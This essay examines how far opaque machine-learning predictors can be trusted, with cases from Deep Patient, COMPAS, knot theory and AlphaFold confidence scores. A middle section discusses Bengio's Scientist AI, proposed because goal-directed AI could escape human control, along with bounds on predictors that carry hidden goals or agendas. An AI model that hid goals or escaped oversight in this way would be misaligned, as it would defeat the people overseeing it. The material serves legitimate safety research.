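- Deep Patient, trained on the records of more than 700,000 patients, predicts 78 medical conditions. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests didn't set these patients apart. Sullivan infers that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to run tests.
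- A face network guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given one gay and one straight person, it picked correctly 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But many of the features it used were matters of grooming and of how people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with such hormones.

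Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is the reverse case, a model that was easy to understand before there was evidence for it. Schelling ran it with coins on a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. Anyone can follow every step, but for many years nobody had tested whether preferences like these affect where real people live. Until someone did, the model showed only how segregation *could* arise. It would have been just as easy to follow if the evidence had shown that it was wrong about the world.

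Sullivan's argument applies only partly to reliability. Evidence about the phenomenon would have counted heavily against Wu and Zhang's classifier, but good evidence that something is predictable doesn't show that a given network predicts it for everyone. The link between appearance and melanoma was well established, yet the melanoma network was unreliable on darker skin because its training images showed mostly white skin.

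Sullivan later gave opacity a larger role in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*. Inductive risk is the risk of harm from accepting a hypothesis that turns out to be false. She argues that the greater this risk, the more outside evidence people need about a model, and the more they need to know about what it relies on. She sets a very high standard for the face network because people have used theories about faces and character to justify racism and eugenics. Its developers had made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Though crude, the maps pointed to superficial features such as make-up and hairstyle, which the accuracy figures did not reveal.

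Under Chow's rule, higher stakes raise the confidence a predictor needs before it answers, but Sullivan's point concerns how much evidence people need before they believe that confidence. A user who raises the threshold from 95% to 99.95% and checks nothing else relies more heavily on confidence scores that may be wrong. Sullivan limits the claim to explanation and understanding, and leaves open whether transparency matters less in some high-stakes uses.

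Grote and colleagues note that the leading methods for explaining networks can be wrong, disagree with one another and fail under deliberate attack. Anyone who uses such a method to judge a network therefore has to judge the method as well.

### Readable models instead of explanations

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would avoid this problem by using models that people can read. An explanation method typically builds a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. The imitation can't be perfect, or people could use it instead of the original. If it matches the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), even a perfect explanation would describe only one arbitrary network among many equally good ones, and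 another training run might have produced a network that worked quite differently.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information, but on data from Broward County, Florida, it did about as well as a short list of rules found by a computer search. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The length of the COMPAS form also makes mistakes more likely. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130).

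Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability always requires giving up accuracy, especially for data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped far more than the choice of algorithm, because the team could find faults in the data and correct false assumptions. For certain high-stakes decisions, she suggests banning black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

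The COMPAS comparison is limited evidence about neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. So the comparison shows that secrecy brought no gain in accuracy, but not that short rules can match a network on images or protein sequences. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. Her ban would not apply where no readable model is as good.

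The rule list isn't a legible theory either. It summarises arrests in one Florida county and gives no reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere, or after the police change whom they arrest. But a judge can easily see which factors it leaves out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

Readability is most useful when the test data contain the same misleading cue that the model relies on. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that used the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine. If the held-out images also contain the word, relying on it can improve the test score. Someone who can see what the model uses might notice the problem before the network is used at a hospital with different machines.

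### Who answers for an opaque result

Koskinen's objection would remain even if a network passed every test. Scientists constantly use results from colleagues in other specialties that they couldn't check themselves. Many philosophers think this requires trust, which is more than the reliance a climber places on a rope, because only a person can betray someone. Scientists trust their colleagues to follow accepted procedures, keep honest records and make defensible choices about which errors to risk, and can hold them responsible if they don't.

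Instruments fit this picture as long as somebody understands them. An astronomer who doesn't know how a detector works can trust the people who built it. Koskinen argues that nobody understands an essentially opaque network well enough to take full responsibility. The tests that Durán and Formanek recommend may justify relying on the network, but its users still have no person to trust.

Koskinen argues that scientists can trust one another even though human minds are opaque, even to their owners, because they don't treat a colleague's private thinking as a justification. A chemist who gets an idea from a dream still has to publish evidence that others can check. When a network's output is itself the evidence, there may be no independent justification to publish. She therefore has no objection to networks that only suggest hypotheses for people to test by other means. She concludes that nobody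 yet has a satisfactory account of how trust works in science that depends on opaque tools, rather than that such tools should be banned.

Calibration and abstention could supply part of that account. A named team can publish a predictor's reliability tables, its coverage for each group and its threshold for abstaining, and take responsibility for them much as an engineer does for the load limit on a bridge. Koskinen considers whether checks on a network could work like the methods scientists use to control human error, but she isn't convinced. The engineer can calculate the limit from the strength of the steel and predict what a heavier lorry would do, whereas the team can vouch only for the cases it tested and for its judgement that the next case is like them.

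## The view that opaque predictors and legible theories should be used together

Koskinen does not object to networks that only suggest ideas for people to test by other means. The philosopher Eamon Duede thinks scientists regularly make breakthroughs this way, and that the network's opacity does no harm in these cases. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants a closer combination, in which a neural network would still answer the questions but would base its answers on theories that people can read.

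### Opaque leads and independent checks

Philosophers of science have long distinguished how people arrive at an idea (the context of discovery) from what justifies believing it (the context of justification). Duede agrees with the critics that opacity is a serious problem when people treat a network's output as a finding. But when researchers use an output only to decide where to look, it needs no justification of its own. A good success rate on held-out cases is reason enough to follow it up.

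One of Duede's cases comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe knots with geometric quantities and algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. They suspected that the two kinds were connected but didn't know how. In 2021, a team that included researchers from DeepMind trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric quantities. The network was about 78% accurate, which convinced the team that a connection existed. The team then measured how strongly each input affected the predictions and found that three mattered most. The mathematicians used these three to build a new quantity, the "natural slope", and conjectured how it was related to the signature.

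The team constructed knots that violated the conjecture, then revised it and proved the revised version. The network doesn't appear in the proof, so nobody has to trust the network to accept the theorem.

Duede's other case has a weaker check. Seismologists trained a network to forecast where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. Given a random place that had an aftershock and a random place that didn't, the network scored the first higher 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the best existing theory. The researchers then found that three known physical quantities, which geophysicists had not thought relevant, explained nearly all the variation in the network's forecasts. Duede argues that the improved theory can be justified without relying on the network, because it fits physical principles and predicts better than the old one. But the theory still depends on the earthquake records.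 If those records had a flaw like the one in Wu and Zhang's photographs, the network and the theory could share it.

When experiments are noisy, the justification also depends on the network's quality. A laboratory test might pass 90% of the compounds that work and 5% of those that don't. A compound that passes then has a 95% chance of working if half of the network's suggestions work, but only a 27% chance if 2% of them do. Two more independent passes would raise that 27% to 99%, so the laboratory can make up for a poor network by testing more. Otherwise it needs to know how often the network's suggestions work.

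### When no independent check is possible

On Duede's account, an output that nobody can check remains only a suggestion, however good the network's record is. This is much stricter than current practice, since most of AlphaFold's predictions would count only as suggestions.

People sometimes have to act on a prediction before they can check it. A town that has to decide tonight whether to evacuate, for example, can't wait to see if the storm arrives. It can rely on the forecaster's record, as Durán would, or look for another reason to believe the forecast. A theory could supply that reason if it applied to this storm and people could examine it.

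### A network that answers from readable theories

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that only explains and predicts. They propose it mainly because they worry that AI systems with goals of their own could escape human control, but they also intend it as a research tool.

The system would have two parts. A *world model* would generate theories that explain the data, written as statements about causes and effects, and give each theory a weight. An *inference machine* would take a question and a possible answer and return the probability that the answer is right.

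The theories are kept separate from the inference machine because stating how something works can be far easier than working out what follows. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing it well takes a large neural network. The equations of quantum physics are also short, yet nobody can solve them exactly for a large molecule. Bengio and colleagues would therefore use real observations to find the theories, then use the theories to generate artificial examples for training the inference machine. These examples could include rare or dangerous situations that an ordinary predictor can't learn about because they are missing from the records. Any errors in the theories would carry over into the examples.

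The weights form a Bayesian posterior. Each theory's weight is proportional to its prior (its weight before the data) multiplied by its likelihood (the probability it gave to the observed data). The prior favours short theories because it halves with every extra bit, or yes-or-no choice, needed to state the theory. If two theories fit equally well and one is 10 bits longer, the shorter one gets 1,024 times the weight. Most earlier work instead put a posterior over a neural network's parameters, which people can't read.

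To answer a question, the system would average the theories' predictions according to their weights. Take an invented compound that researchers have tested on liver tissue, but only at low doses. On the *constant theory*, it damages 1% of samples at any dose. On the *threshold theory*, it damages 1% at low doses but 60% above a certain dose. Both fit the low-dose data equally well. If the threshold theory takes three more bits to state, the weights are 8/9 and 1/9, and the chance of damage at a high dose is:

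8/9 × 1% + 1/9 × 60% ≈ 7.6%

A system that chose the best theory would put it at 1%. If the user's limit is 5%, that system would approve the high dose and the averaging system would not. At low doses the theories agree, and both systems give 1%. The averaging system becomes cautious only where the theories disagree, so it needs no separate measure of how unusual the new case is.

But this caution depends heavily on the prior. Three bits is very little for describing a threshold. If it took 10 bits, the average would be about 1.1%, and the system would approve the dose. More low-dose tests wouldn't help, because both theories predict the same results. Bengio and colleagues count on the same penalty to suppress theories that contain a hidden agenda, since an agenda takes extra bits to describe. A real exception to a simple rule also takes extra bits, and the prior penalises both equally. A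 theory's length also depends on the language it is written in, and the 2025 paper leaves open how to choose that language.

### A bound from the most alarming plausible theory

An average across theories can also understate a danger when the correct theory has little weight. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories in which one is correct, but it isn't known which. If that theory predicts harm and the others don't, the average will be too low. Using the highest estimate of harm from any theory avoids this, because it can't be lower than the correct theory's estimate. But some theory will predict disaster from almost anything, so this method needs a rule for excluding implausible theories without excluding the correct one.

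The simpler of the paper's two main results assumes that all observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, which rules out distribution shift. Under this assumption, the true theory eventually outweighs every other. From some point on, the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm gives an upper bound on the true chance of harm, but a user can't tell from the theorem when that point has been reached.

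The more general result allows the data to change over time. Under Bayesian updating, if the data come from the true theory, 1 divided by that theory's weight never rises on average. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. So the true theory's weight has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 5% of its prior.

The user then sets a cutoff, *α*, below 5% of the true theory's prior. The rule ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least *α* times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. That combined weight can't exceed 1, so the true theory stays in the set as long as its weight stays above *α*. So with at least 95% probability, the highest chance of harm under any theory in the set is at least the true chance, for every question and at every time.

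In the tissue example, the threshold theory's prior is 1/9, so *α* must be below 0.56%. The table uses 0.5%.

| High-dose samples so far | Weight of threshold theory | Average chance of damage | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11.1% | 7.6% | 60% |
| three, all undamaged | 0.8% | 1.5% | 60% |
| four, all undamaged | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1% |
| one, damaged | 88.2% | 53.1% | 60% |

The fourth undamaged sample removes the threshold theory from the set. If that theory is true, the chance of four undamaged samples in a row is 2.6%, within the 5% allowed. After three samples, the bound is still 40 times the average.

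Users of opaque predictors most want a guarantee that holds when the data change. This one requires the true theory to be on the list from the start, with a prior above zero, and to correctly describe how conditions change. Otherwise, the bound can fail. The user also has to set *α* without knowing which theory is true or what its prior is. The proof assumes exact posteriors, which nobody can calculate for a rich set of theories.

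Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated game with 10 options and 1,024 theories about the reward from each option. A reward above a set limit caused an explosion and ended the game. With *α* close to 0, the rule rejected almost every move, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were common when *α* was close to 1, because the rule rejected few moves. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theories all had the same prior, so the 95% guarantee would need an *α* below about 0.005%, where the rule would probably reject nearly every move.

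Even a rule that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted any move with up to a 10% chance of one. A 10% risk per turn gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion over the game's 25 turns.

### What stays opaque

The inference machine is itself a neural network, and Bengio and colleagues accept that its answers to particular questions will generally remain uninterpretable. They compare it to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges by intuition where a stream will go. A user could ask for the leading theories and for more detail on any step, but could not follow the whole calculation.

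The readable theories would still make the network easier to test. A user can calculate that the answer in the tissue example should be 7.6%, so if the network returns 2%, the user knows it has made a mistake before anyone tests a high-dose sample. With an ordinary opaque predictor, the user would have to wait for outcomes. This test works only when the theories are simple enough to average exactly, so it would not cover the network's larger calculations.

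The world model can fail by missing a theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to finding all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, since there may always be another left to find. In the tissue example, a system that had not generated the threshold theory would report 1% and detect no disagreement. They would give the system all existing human theories to consider, which helps only if somebody has already thought of the right one. They also allow a theory to contain a specialised machine-learned predictor as a last resort. In protein folding, where nobody has a general theory, the system might end up using such a predictor, and the theory would then be partly opaque too.

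Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that testing can never make a large neural network trustworthy, because nobody can state a manageable theory of how it works. Worden compares such a network to a calculator that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If the calculator passes 120 tests, Worden argues, its users know only that those 120 answers are right. This goes too far, because if the testers drew the 120 questions at random from those that people will ask, and the calculator got them all right, the testers could be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of its answers are wrong.

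Worden would build the world model from conventional software or explicit rules and let it veto the network's outputs. People could then understand the part in control. But working out the exact consequences of rich theories takes too long, so Bengio and colleagues turned to a neural network.

### Questions nobody can check

Some questions, such as what a person intended, have no outcome to compare with the answer. Suppose a system gives priors of 80% and 20% to two theories that predict the same observations but disagree about the intention. No data will change those weights, so the system will always give the first theory's answer a probability of 80%. With the priors reversed, it would give that answer 20%, and its record on every checkable question would be the same. Good calibration on checkable questions therefore can't show which of the two answers is right.

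The 2024 paper gives a practical example with two theories, one of when harm occurs and the other of when somebody *records* harm. As long as the recording works, the data can't distinguish them. The cautious rule should keep both theories, which is safer than choosing one but doesn't settle which is true.

In July 2026, LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025 to develop Scientist AI, published its main technical paper on the system, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). They propose labelling the training data to separate facts from claims. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations would be labelled as facts. Most other text would be labelled as a record that a source made a claim, and the system would have to estimate separately whether the claim was true. A user could then ask whether a compound is toxic, not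 just what a toxicologist would write.

The authors expect this to work even for subjects with few direct measurements, because one fact can explain many people's reports. They present this as an unproven premise to test. But a shared mistake can also explain many reports. Before the clinical trials, "radical mastectomy works better" and "surgeons believe that it does" would have fitted surgeons' writings about equally well. The trials distinguished between these claims, but some questions have no comparable test.

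Bengio and colleagues also prove that, with enough training, overconfident answers become vanishingly rare among the questions people ask. An answer would be overconfident if, for example, it were above 95% when the exact posterior was below 90%. However, the proof assumes that the network's answers converge on the exact posterior for almost all of those questions, which is much of what a sceptic would doubt. Individual answers can still be overconfident.

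This result applies to uncheckable questions because the posterior is a definite number even when the truth can't be checked. For example, the theories, the prior and the data determine a correct probability that a person meant to deceive, and the network's estimate may be close to it or far from it. If the network's answers are known to be within two percentage points of the posterior, a user with a 5% limit can stay within it by acting only on estimates below 3%. But the paper leaves measuring that gap to future work. Bengio argued in an earlier talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. It could still be mistaken, because the posterior itself can be wrong.

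The 2026 paper also assumes that every mechanism behind future events was already at work in the past, which allows for new combinations of familiar causes but not for a wholly new cause. Its main theorem limits the probability that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to cause serious harm, as they might if it had hidden goals. That probability is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by the most that training can increase that share. If the share were one in a million and training could raise it 100-fold, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that both numbers are small but doesn't measure them. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary errors caused by too little data or computing power, which are the main concern for someone using a protein or weather predictor.

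Researchers can make some hidden facts checkable by creating those facts themselves. In an experiment that LawZero describes, a team disturbed the internal activity of existing language models as the models processed a chosen sentence, then asked which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. The team could check the answers because it had caused the disturbance. Researchers have no known right answers to check against when they ask what a model has come to believe in training.

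LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety argument as a formal case resting on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system. Until they finish it, nobody can draw up its reliability table, even for questions with known answers.

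## Does a confidence score hold for new kinds of protein?

AlphaFold's predicted protein structures have come with confidence scores since 2021, and laboratories have solved many of the same structures by experiment. Scientist AI still lacks this kind of record. The scores might also be an answer to Zakharova's objection that success on tested proteins doesn't justify trust in a protein of a different kind. If the score fell whenever a protein's unfamiliarity made the prediction less accurate, users could rely on high-scoring predictions and test the rest in a laboratory, without needing a theory of how proteins fold.

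### How AlphaFold scores its own predictions

A protein is a chain of small units called residues. AlphaFold 2, the 2021 version, gives each residue a score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). The score estimates how well the predicted structure around that residue would agree with an experimental one, according to *pLDDT*, a training page from EMBL-EBI, the institute that hosts the AlphaFold database.

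The underlying test compares each residue's distances to its neighbours in the predicted and experimental structures. Its neighbours are all the other residues within 15 ångströms (Å) of it in the experimental structure. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.) The test calculates the shares of predicted distances that are within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å of the experimental ones, and the score is the average of those four shares. If a residue has 20 neighbours and 12, 16, 19 and 20 of the distances fall within the four limits, the shares are 60%, 80%, 95% and 100%, and the score is about 84.

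AlphaFold's developers calculated this score for the network's predictions of known structures and trained an extra part of the network to estimate it. A new protein has no known structure to compare with, so the user gets only the estimate. A pLDDT of 90 therefore means an expected test score of 90, not a 90% chance that the residue is in the right place. Because the network learned to estimate the score from known structures, the estimate may be wrong for a protein unlike them.

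Many proteins have several compact parts, called domains, joined by flexible links. A prediction can get each domain right but the angle between them wrong, and pLDDT doesn't reflect this error because it covers only nearby residues. AlphaFold's second score, the predicted aligned error (PAE), does. If the predicted structure were laid over the real one so that they matched at residue A, residue B would be some distance from its true position. PAE estimates that distance for every pair of residues. The network assigns a probability to each of 64 ranges of error between 0 and 31.5 Å, and PAE is the average error weighted by those probabilities.

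Newer models also predict how proteins bind other molecules, and turn the same probabilities into summary scores between 0 and 1. The most important is ipTM, which counts only pairs that link two different molecules, such as a protein and a drug. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) gives the overall confidence score of Boltz-2, an open rival to AlphaFold 3, as 0.8 times the average pLDDT plus 0.2 times ipTM. If the protein is easy to predict, this score can be high even when the prediction for the drug is uncertain. For example, an average pLDDT of 0.95 (on a scale of 0 to 1) and an ipTM of 0.30 give an overall score of 0.82.

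None of these scores estimates how tightly two molecules bind, although people sometimes use them that way. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Computational Models for Antibody--Antigen Binding Affinity* (2025) compared ipTM with the measured binding strength of antibodies. The average correlation was −0.023 for AlphaFold 3 and 0.132 for Boltz-2, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

### How AlphaFold 2's scores compared with experiments

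X-ray crystallography produces a map of where a protein's electrons are, and researchers build a model to fit it. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with 102 high-quality maps that they had calculated without using the published models. The average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the published models, so where a prediction and a published model disagreed, the prediction was usually wrong.

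The team then measured how far each residue in the predictions was from its position in the published model.

| pLDDT | Share of residues | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| below 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The score correctly ranked the residues by accuracy. Some disagreement between predicted and experimental structures is normal because proteins flex. When laboratories crystallised the same protein in two different ways, the median difference was 0.3 Å, and 5% of residues differed by more than 2 Å. Even at the highest confidence, AlphaFold 2's errors were about twice as large.

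As a rule for abstaining, the score did less than the table suggests. By these figures, about 13% of all residues were off by more than 2 Å. Refusing everything at or below 90 would have cut this only to 10%, because about two-thirds of the large errors were in the top band. The same rule would refuse nearly two-thirds of the residues in human proteins, since only 36% of those score above 90. (The sample also had few low-scoring residues, so the figures for the bottom two rows are less certain.)

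Drug designers also need the positions of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the protein's backbone. Among residues scoring 70 or more, 20% of side chains differed from the published model, and 7% of all those checked clearly contradicted the experimental data. The rate was also 7% among the residues that the original papers had discussed by name, so the errors also affected parts that researchers cared about.

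These structures dated from December 2021 to May 2022, after AlphaFold 2's release, so the network had not trained on them. But they were not necessarily new kinds of structure. Terwilliger and colleagues chose cases that had probably been hard to solve by experiment, and did not sort them by similarity to the training data.

### Confident structures for proteins without one

Disordered regions are a better test of unfamiliar cases. These stretches of protein have no fixed shape, so they rarely appear in the archive that AlphaFold learned from. Software that predicts disorder labels about 3.5 million human residues as disordered. AlphaFold 2 gives 14.3% of them a pLDDT of at least 70, and 4.5% a score of at least 90. The share scoring at least 70 is even higher, at 29.5%, among human regions in a database of experimentally confirmed disorder, so mislabelling by the software doesn't explain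 the high scores.

Many of these scores are partly justified, because some disordered regions fold when they bind a partner or when the cell modifies them chemically, and AlphaFold 2 tends to predict the folded shape. In about 350 regions known to behave this way, around 60% of residues got a score of at least 70. EMBL-EBI's example is 4E-BP2, a protein that helps control how cells make other proteins. AlphaFold 2 confidently predicts a helix that 4E-BP2 forms only when bound to its partner. The bound structure was in the training data, so the network may have memorized it. But only 4% of the high-scoring disordered sequences matched anything in the archive, so memorization of closely related proteins can't explain most of the high scores.

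The finding shows that a high-scoring prediction can match a shape the protein is able to take but not the shape it has in a given experiment. Nobody has tested most of these regions with their partners present, so the finding does not show that 15% of the predictions are false.

Low scores are ambiguous too. A region can score below 50 because it has no fixed shape or because AlphaFold 2 lacks the information to predict its shape. The first is close to aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic. An experiment to find the structure could succeed in the second case but would be wasted in the first, and a laboratory can't tell from the score which case it has.

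### Familiar and unfamiliar drug complexes

AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and similar models predict the structure of a protein together with its ligand, a smaller molecule, such as a drug, that binds to it. They start from randomly placed atoms and refine the positions step by step, so repeated runs can give different structures. The ligand's position and orientation are called its pose, and researchers commonly count a pose as correct if it is within 2 Å of the experimental one.

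In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested four cofolding models on 2,600 protein–ligand systems published after the models' training data ended. They compared each system with the most similar one in the training data, counting two systems as similar only if they had similar ligands in similar poses and similar pockets. All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. AlphaFold 3 predicted 23.3% of poses correctly in the group least similar to the training data, according to Clinical Laboratory International, a trade magazine.

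The unfamiliar systems were not physically harder. A conventional docking program, which fits ligands into a pocket using approximate physics, did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar systems when the team gave it the correct shape of the protein. The models usually predicted the protein's shape well, even in unfamiliar systems. They failed mostly when a ligand took a new pose in a familiar pocket, so a user who checked only whether the protein was new would have missed the problem.

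Much of the success on familiar systems may come from memorization. A crude method that copied the ligand's pose from the most similar training example did almost as well as AlphaFold 3 on the most familiar systems. *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* describes a similar result in a blind antiviral challenge, where several entries based on AlphaFold 3 or Boltz-1 got more than 80% of poses right, but a baseline that only fitted new ligands to known ones got about 70%.

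More data did not solve this for Boltz-2, which trained on nearly two more years of structures than Boltz-1. The extra data made more of the test cases familiar but did not noticeably improve results on the unfamiliar ones. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company related to Google DeepMind, announced in February that its newer IsoDDE system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar group, to 50%. Half of the poses are still wrong, and the company did not report in the announcement whether a confidence score can identify them. It keeps the system in-house, as Scientific American reported, so outside researchers can't test this.

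### Whether confidence fell with accuracy

Škrinjar and colleagues did run this test on the four older models. For each model, they chose the ipTM threshold that best separated correct poses from wrong ones. They then took 250 correct and 250 wrong predictions at each level of familiarity and checked how many the threshold classified correctly. It classified 70–90% correctly for Boltz-1 and less than 75% for the others, with no clear decline for unfamiliar systems.

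This result comes from equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, which hides the effect of falling accuracy. Suppose a threshold always accepts 70% of correct poses and 30% of wrong ones. If 80% of all poses are correct, as they might be for familiar systems, then 90% of the accepted ones are correct. If only 23.3% are correct, as in AlphaFold 3's least familiar group, then about 41% of the accepted ones are. As with Wu and Zhang's classifier, the score separates right from wrong equally well in both groups, but an accepted pose is much less likely to be correct in the second.

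*Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark to test seven models, including AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2. On average, a random correct prediction had a higher ipTM than a random wrong one 75.7% of the time. Among the tenth of cases with the highest ipTM, 92.1% were correct, compared with 27.3% of the lowest tenth. The score therefore helps separate correct from wrong predictions across cases, but it was much less useful for choosing among the 25 poses a model generated for one case. Picking the pose with the highest ipTM gave a correct answer 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for picking at random. The difference was small partly because about three-quarters of the sets of poses were either all correct or all wrong.

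Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, ran a harsher test by altering proteins so that the ligand should no longer fit. One example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. In separate tests, they replaced the 11 residues touching the ATP with glycine (which has almost no side chain), bulky phenylalanine, or residues with opposite properties. All four models they tested, including AlphaFold 3, still mostly placed the ATP in or near the original pocket, sometimes with overlapping atoms.

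The team checked its expectations with physics simulations. The ATP was bound 61% of the time in the original protein, 42% with glycine, and 0% with phenylalanine or the opposite residues. Predicting that the ATP would stay in place was therefore a clear error in two of the three tests, but defensible in the glycine test.

They then altered 285 other complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on each. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, 78% had the correct pose before any change. Afterwards, 42–52% still put the ligand in the original pose, depending on the type of change, and this rate depended little on the confidence score. There were no simulations or experiments for most of these complexes, so some ligands might really have stayed. But it is implausible that so many would stay in pockets filled with phenylalanine. One likely reason for the failure is that AlphaFold 3 also searches for related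 natural proteins to use as input, and changing a few residues hardly alters which ones it finds.

Few users will fill a binding pocket with phenylalanine, but many study mutations that stop a drug from working. In those studies, a high confidence score for a predicted pose is weak evidence that the drug still binds the mutated protein.

### A familiar protein with new ligands

The best counter-evidence comes from a drug-discovery project. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions against unpublished crystal structures of hundreds of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19. On the 489 structures good enough to use, AlphaFold 3 got about 70% of poses right, Boltz-2 53% and a conventional docking program 40%. AlphaFold 3's confidence score was informative,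 since a correct pose scored higher than a wrong one about 76% of the time. Neither accuracy nor the usefulness of the score clearly declined for ligands chemically unlike those in the training data.

This seems to contradict Škrinjar and colleagues, but the two teams measured novelty differently. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures, whereas Škrinjar and colleagues compared how ligands sat in their pockets, and a chemically new ligand can still bind in a familiar way. Up to 326 of the project's earlier Mac1 ligands were already in public databases, and most of the new ones belonged to four chemical families. I think the result is good news for chemists modifying known ligands of a well-studied protein, but little evidence about a new pocket.

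Even on Mac1, AlphaFold 3 missed the change in all 20 structures where a loop of the protein had swung open by about 8 Å. Its confidence was 86.4 for one ligand that every method placed wrongly.

The scores did worst at predicting whether a molecule binds at all. Kim and colleagues took compounds that laboratories had tested against three other proteins and checked whether AlphaFold 3's confidence was higher for those that bound. A random binder outscored a random non-binder 61%, 56% and 46% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The docking program ranked the binder higher 71–79% of the time, though it had the advantage of having helped select the compounds. AlphaFold 3's score estimates whether a pose is right assuming the molecule binds, and a molecule that doesn't bind has no right pose.

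### Recalibrating for a new kind of case

Users can turn a confidence score into a probability if they have some cases with known answers. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, did this for protein complexes by fitting a curve from the confidence score ipTM to the observed success rate. Their only restriction was that a higher score could never mean a lower probability. On data like those used for the fitting, the probabilities closely matched the actual success rates.

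They then took the curve, which they had fitted to one kind of complex, and applied it unchanged to 304 complexes of another kind from a different source. By two of their three standards of quality, the curve gave worse probabilities for these complexes than treating the raw ipTM as a probability.

Fitting a new curve on complexes from the new source fixed most of this. About 30 complexes were enough to improve on the raw score at the two looser standards, and as few as five helped at the strictest, where the raw score had been furthest off. That is few by the standards of machine learning, but each one needs a solved structure, and there may be none for a truly new kind of complex. Like the recalibration that Rabanser and Papernot tested, the new curve leaves the order of the cases unchanged.

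Users without solved structures can instead run the model repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. Broster and colleagues scored the agreement among each set of 25 poses, and a correct prediction outscored a wrong one 86.6% of the time, compared with 75.7% for ipTM. Agreement was informative in unfamiliar cases too, with 82.4% of predictions correct (169 of 205) when the poses agreed closely but the training data held nothing very similar. Only 30.7% were correct (65 of 212) when the poses disagreed despite a close match in the training data. But a model can give the same wrong answer 25 times. This would be especially likely if it reproduced a memorized pose for an altered binding site, a case the study did not include.

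### What each score level allows

For a single protein, the evidence on AlphaFold 2 supports different uses at different levels of pLDDT:

- Above 90, the backbone is usually good enough for comparing proteins or planning experiments. Anyone designing a drug around particular side chains should still check them by experiment.
- From 70 to 90, the overall fold is usually right, but between a fifth and a third of residues may be off by more than 2 Å.
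- From 50 to 70, the coordinates are at best a suggestion to test.
- Below 50, users should ignore the coordinates and find out whether the region is disordered.

At every level, users who care about how domains are arranged also need PAE. Predictions are safest to use when new data will expose a mistake. Crystallographers, for example, use them as starting models for interpreting their own measurements, which can reveal errors in parts of the prediction. *AlphaFold two years on* describes software that converts pLDDT into an estimate of the uncertainty in each atom's position.

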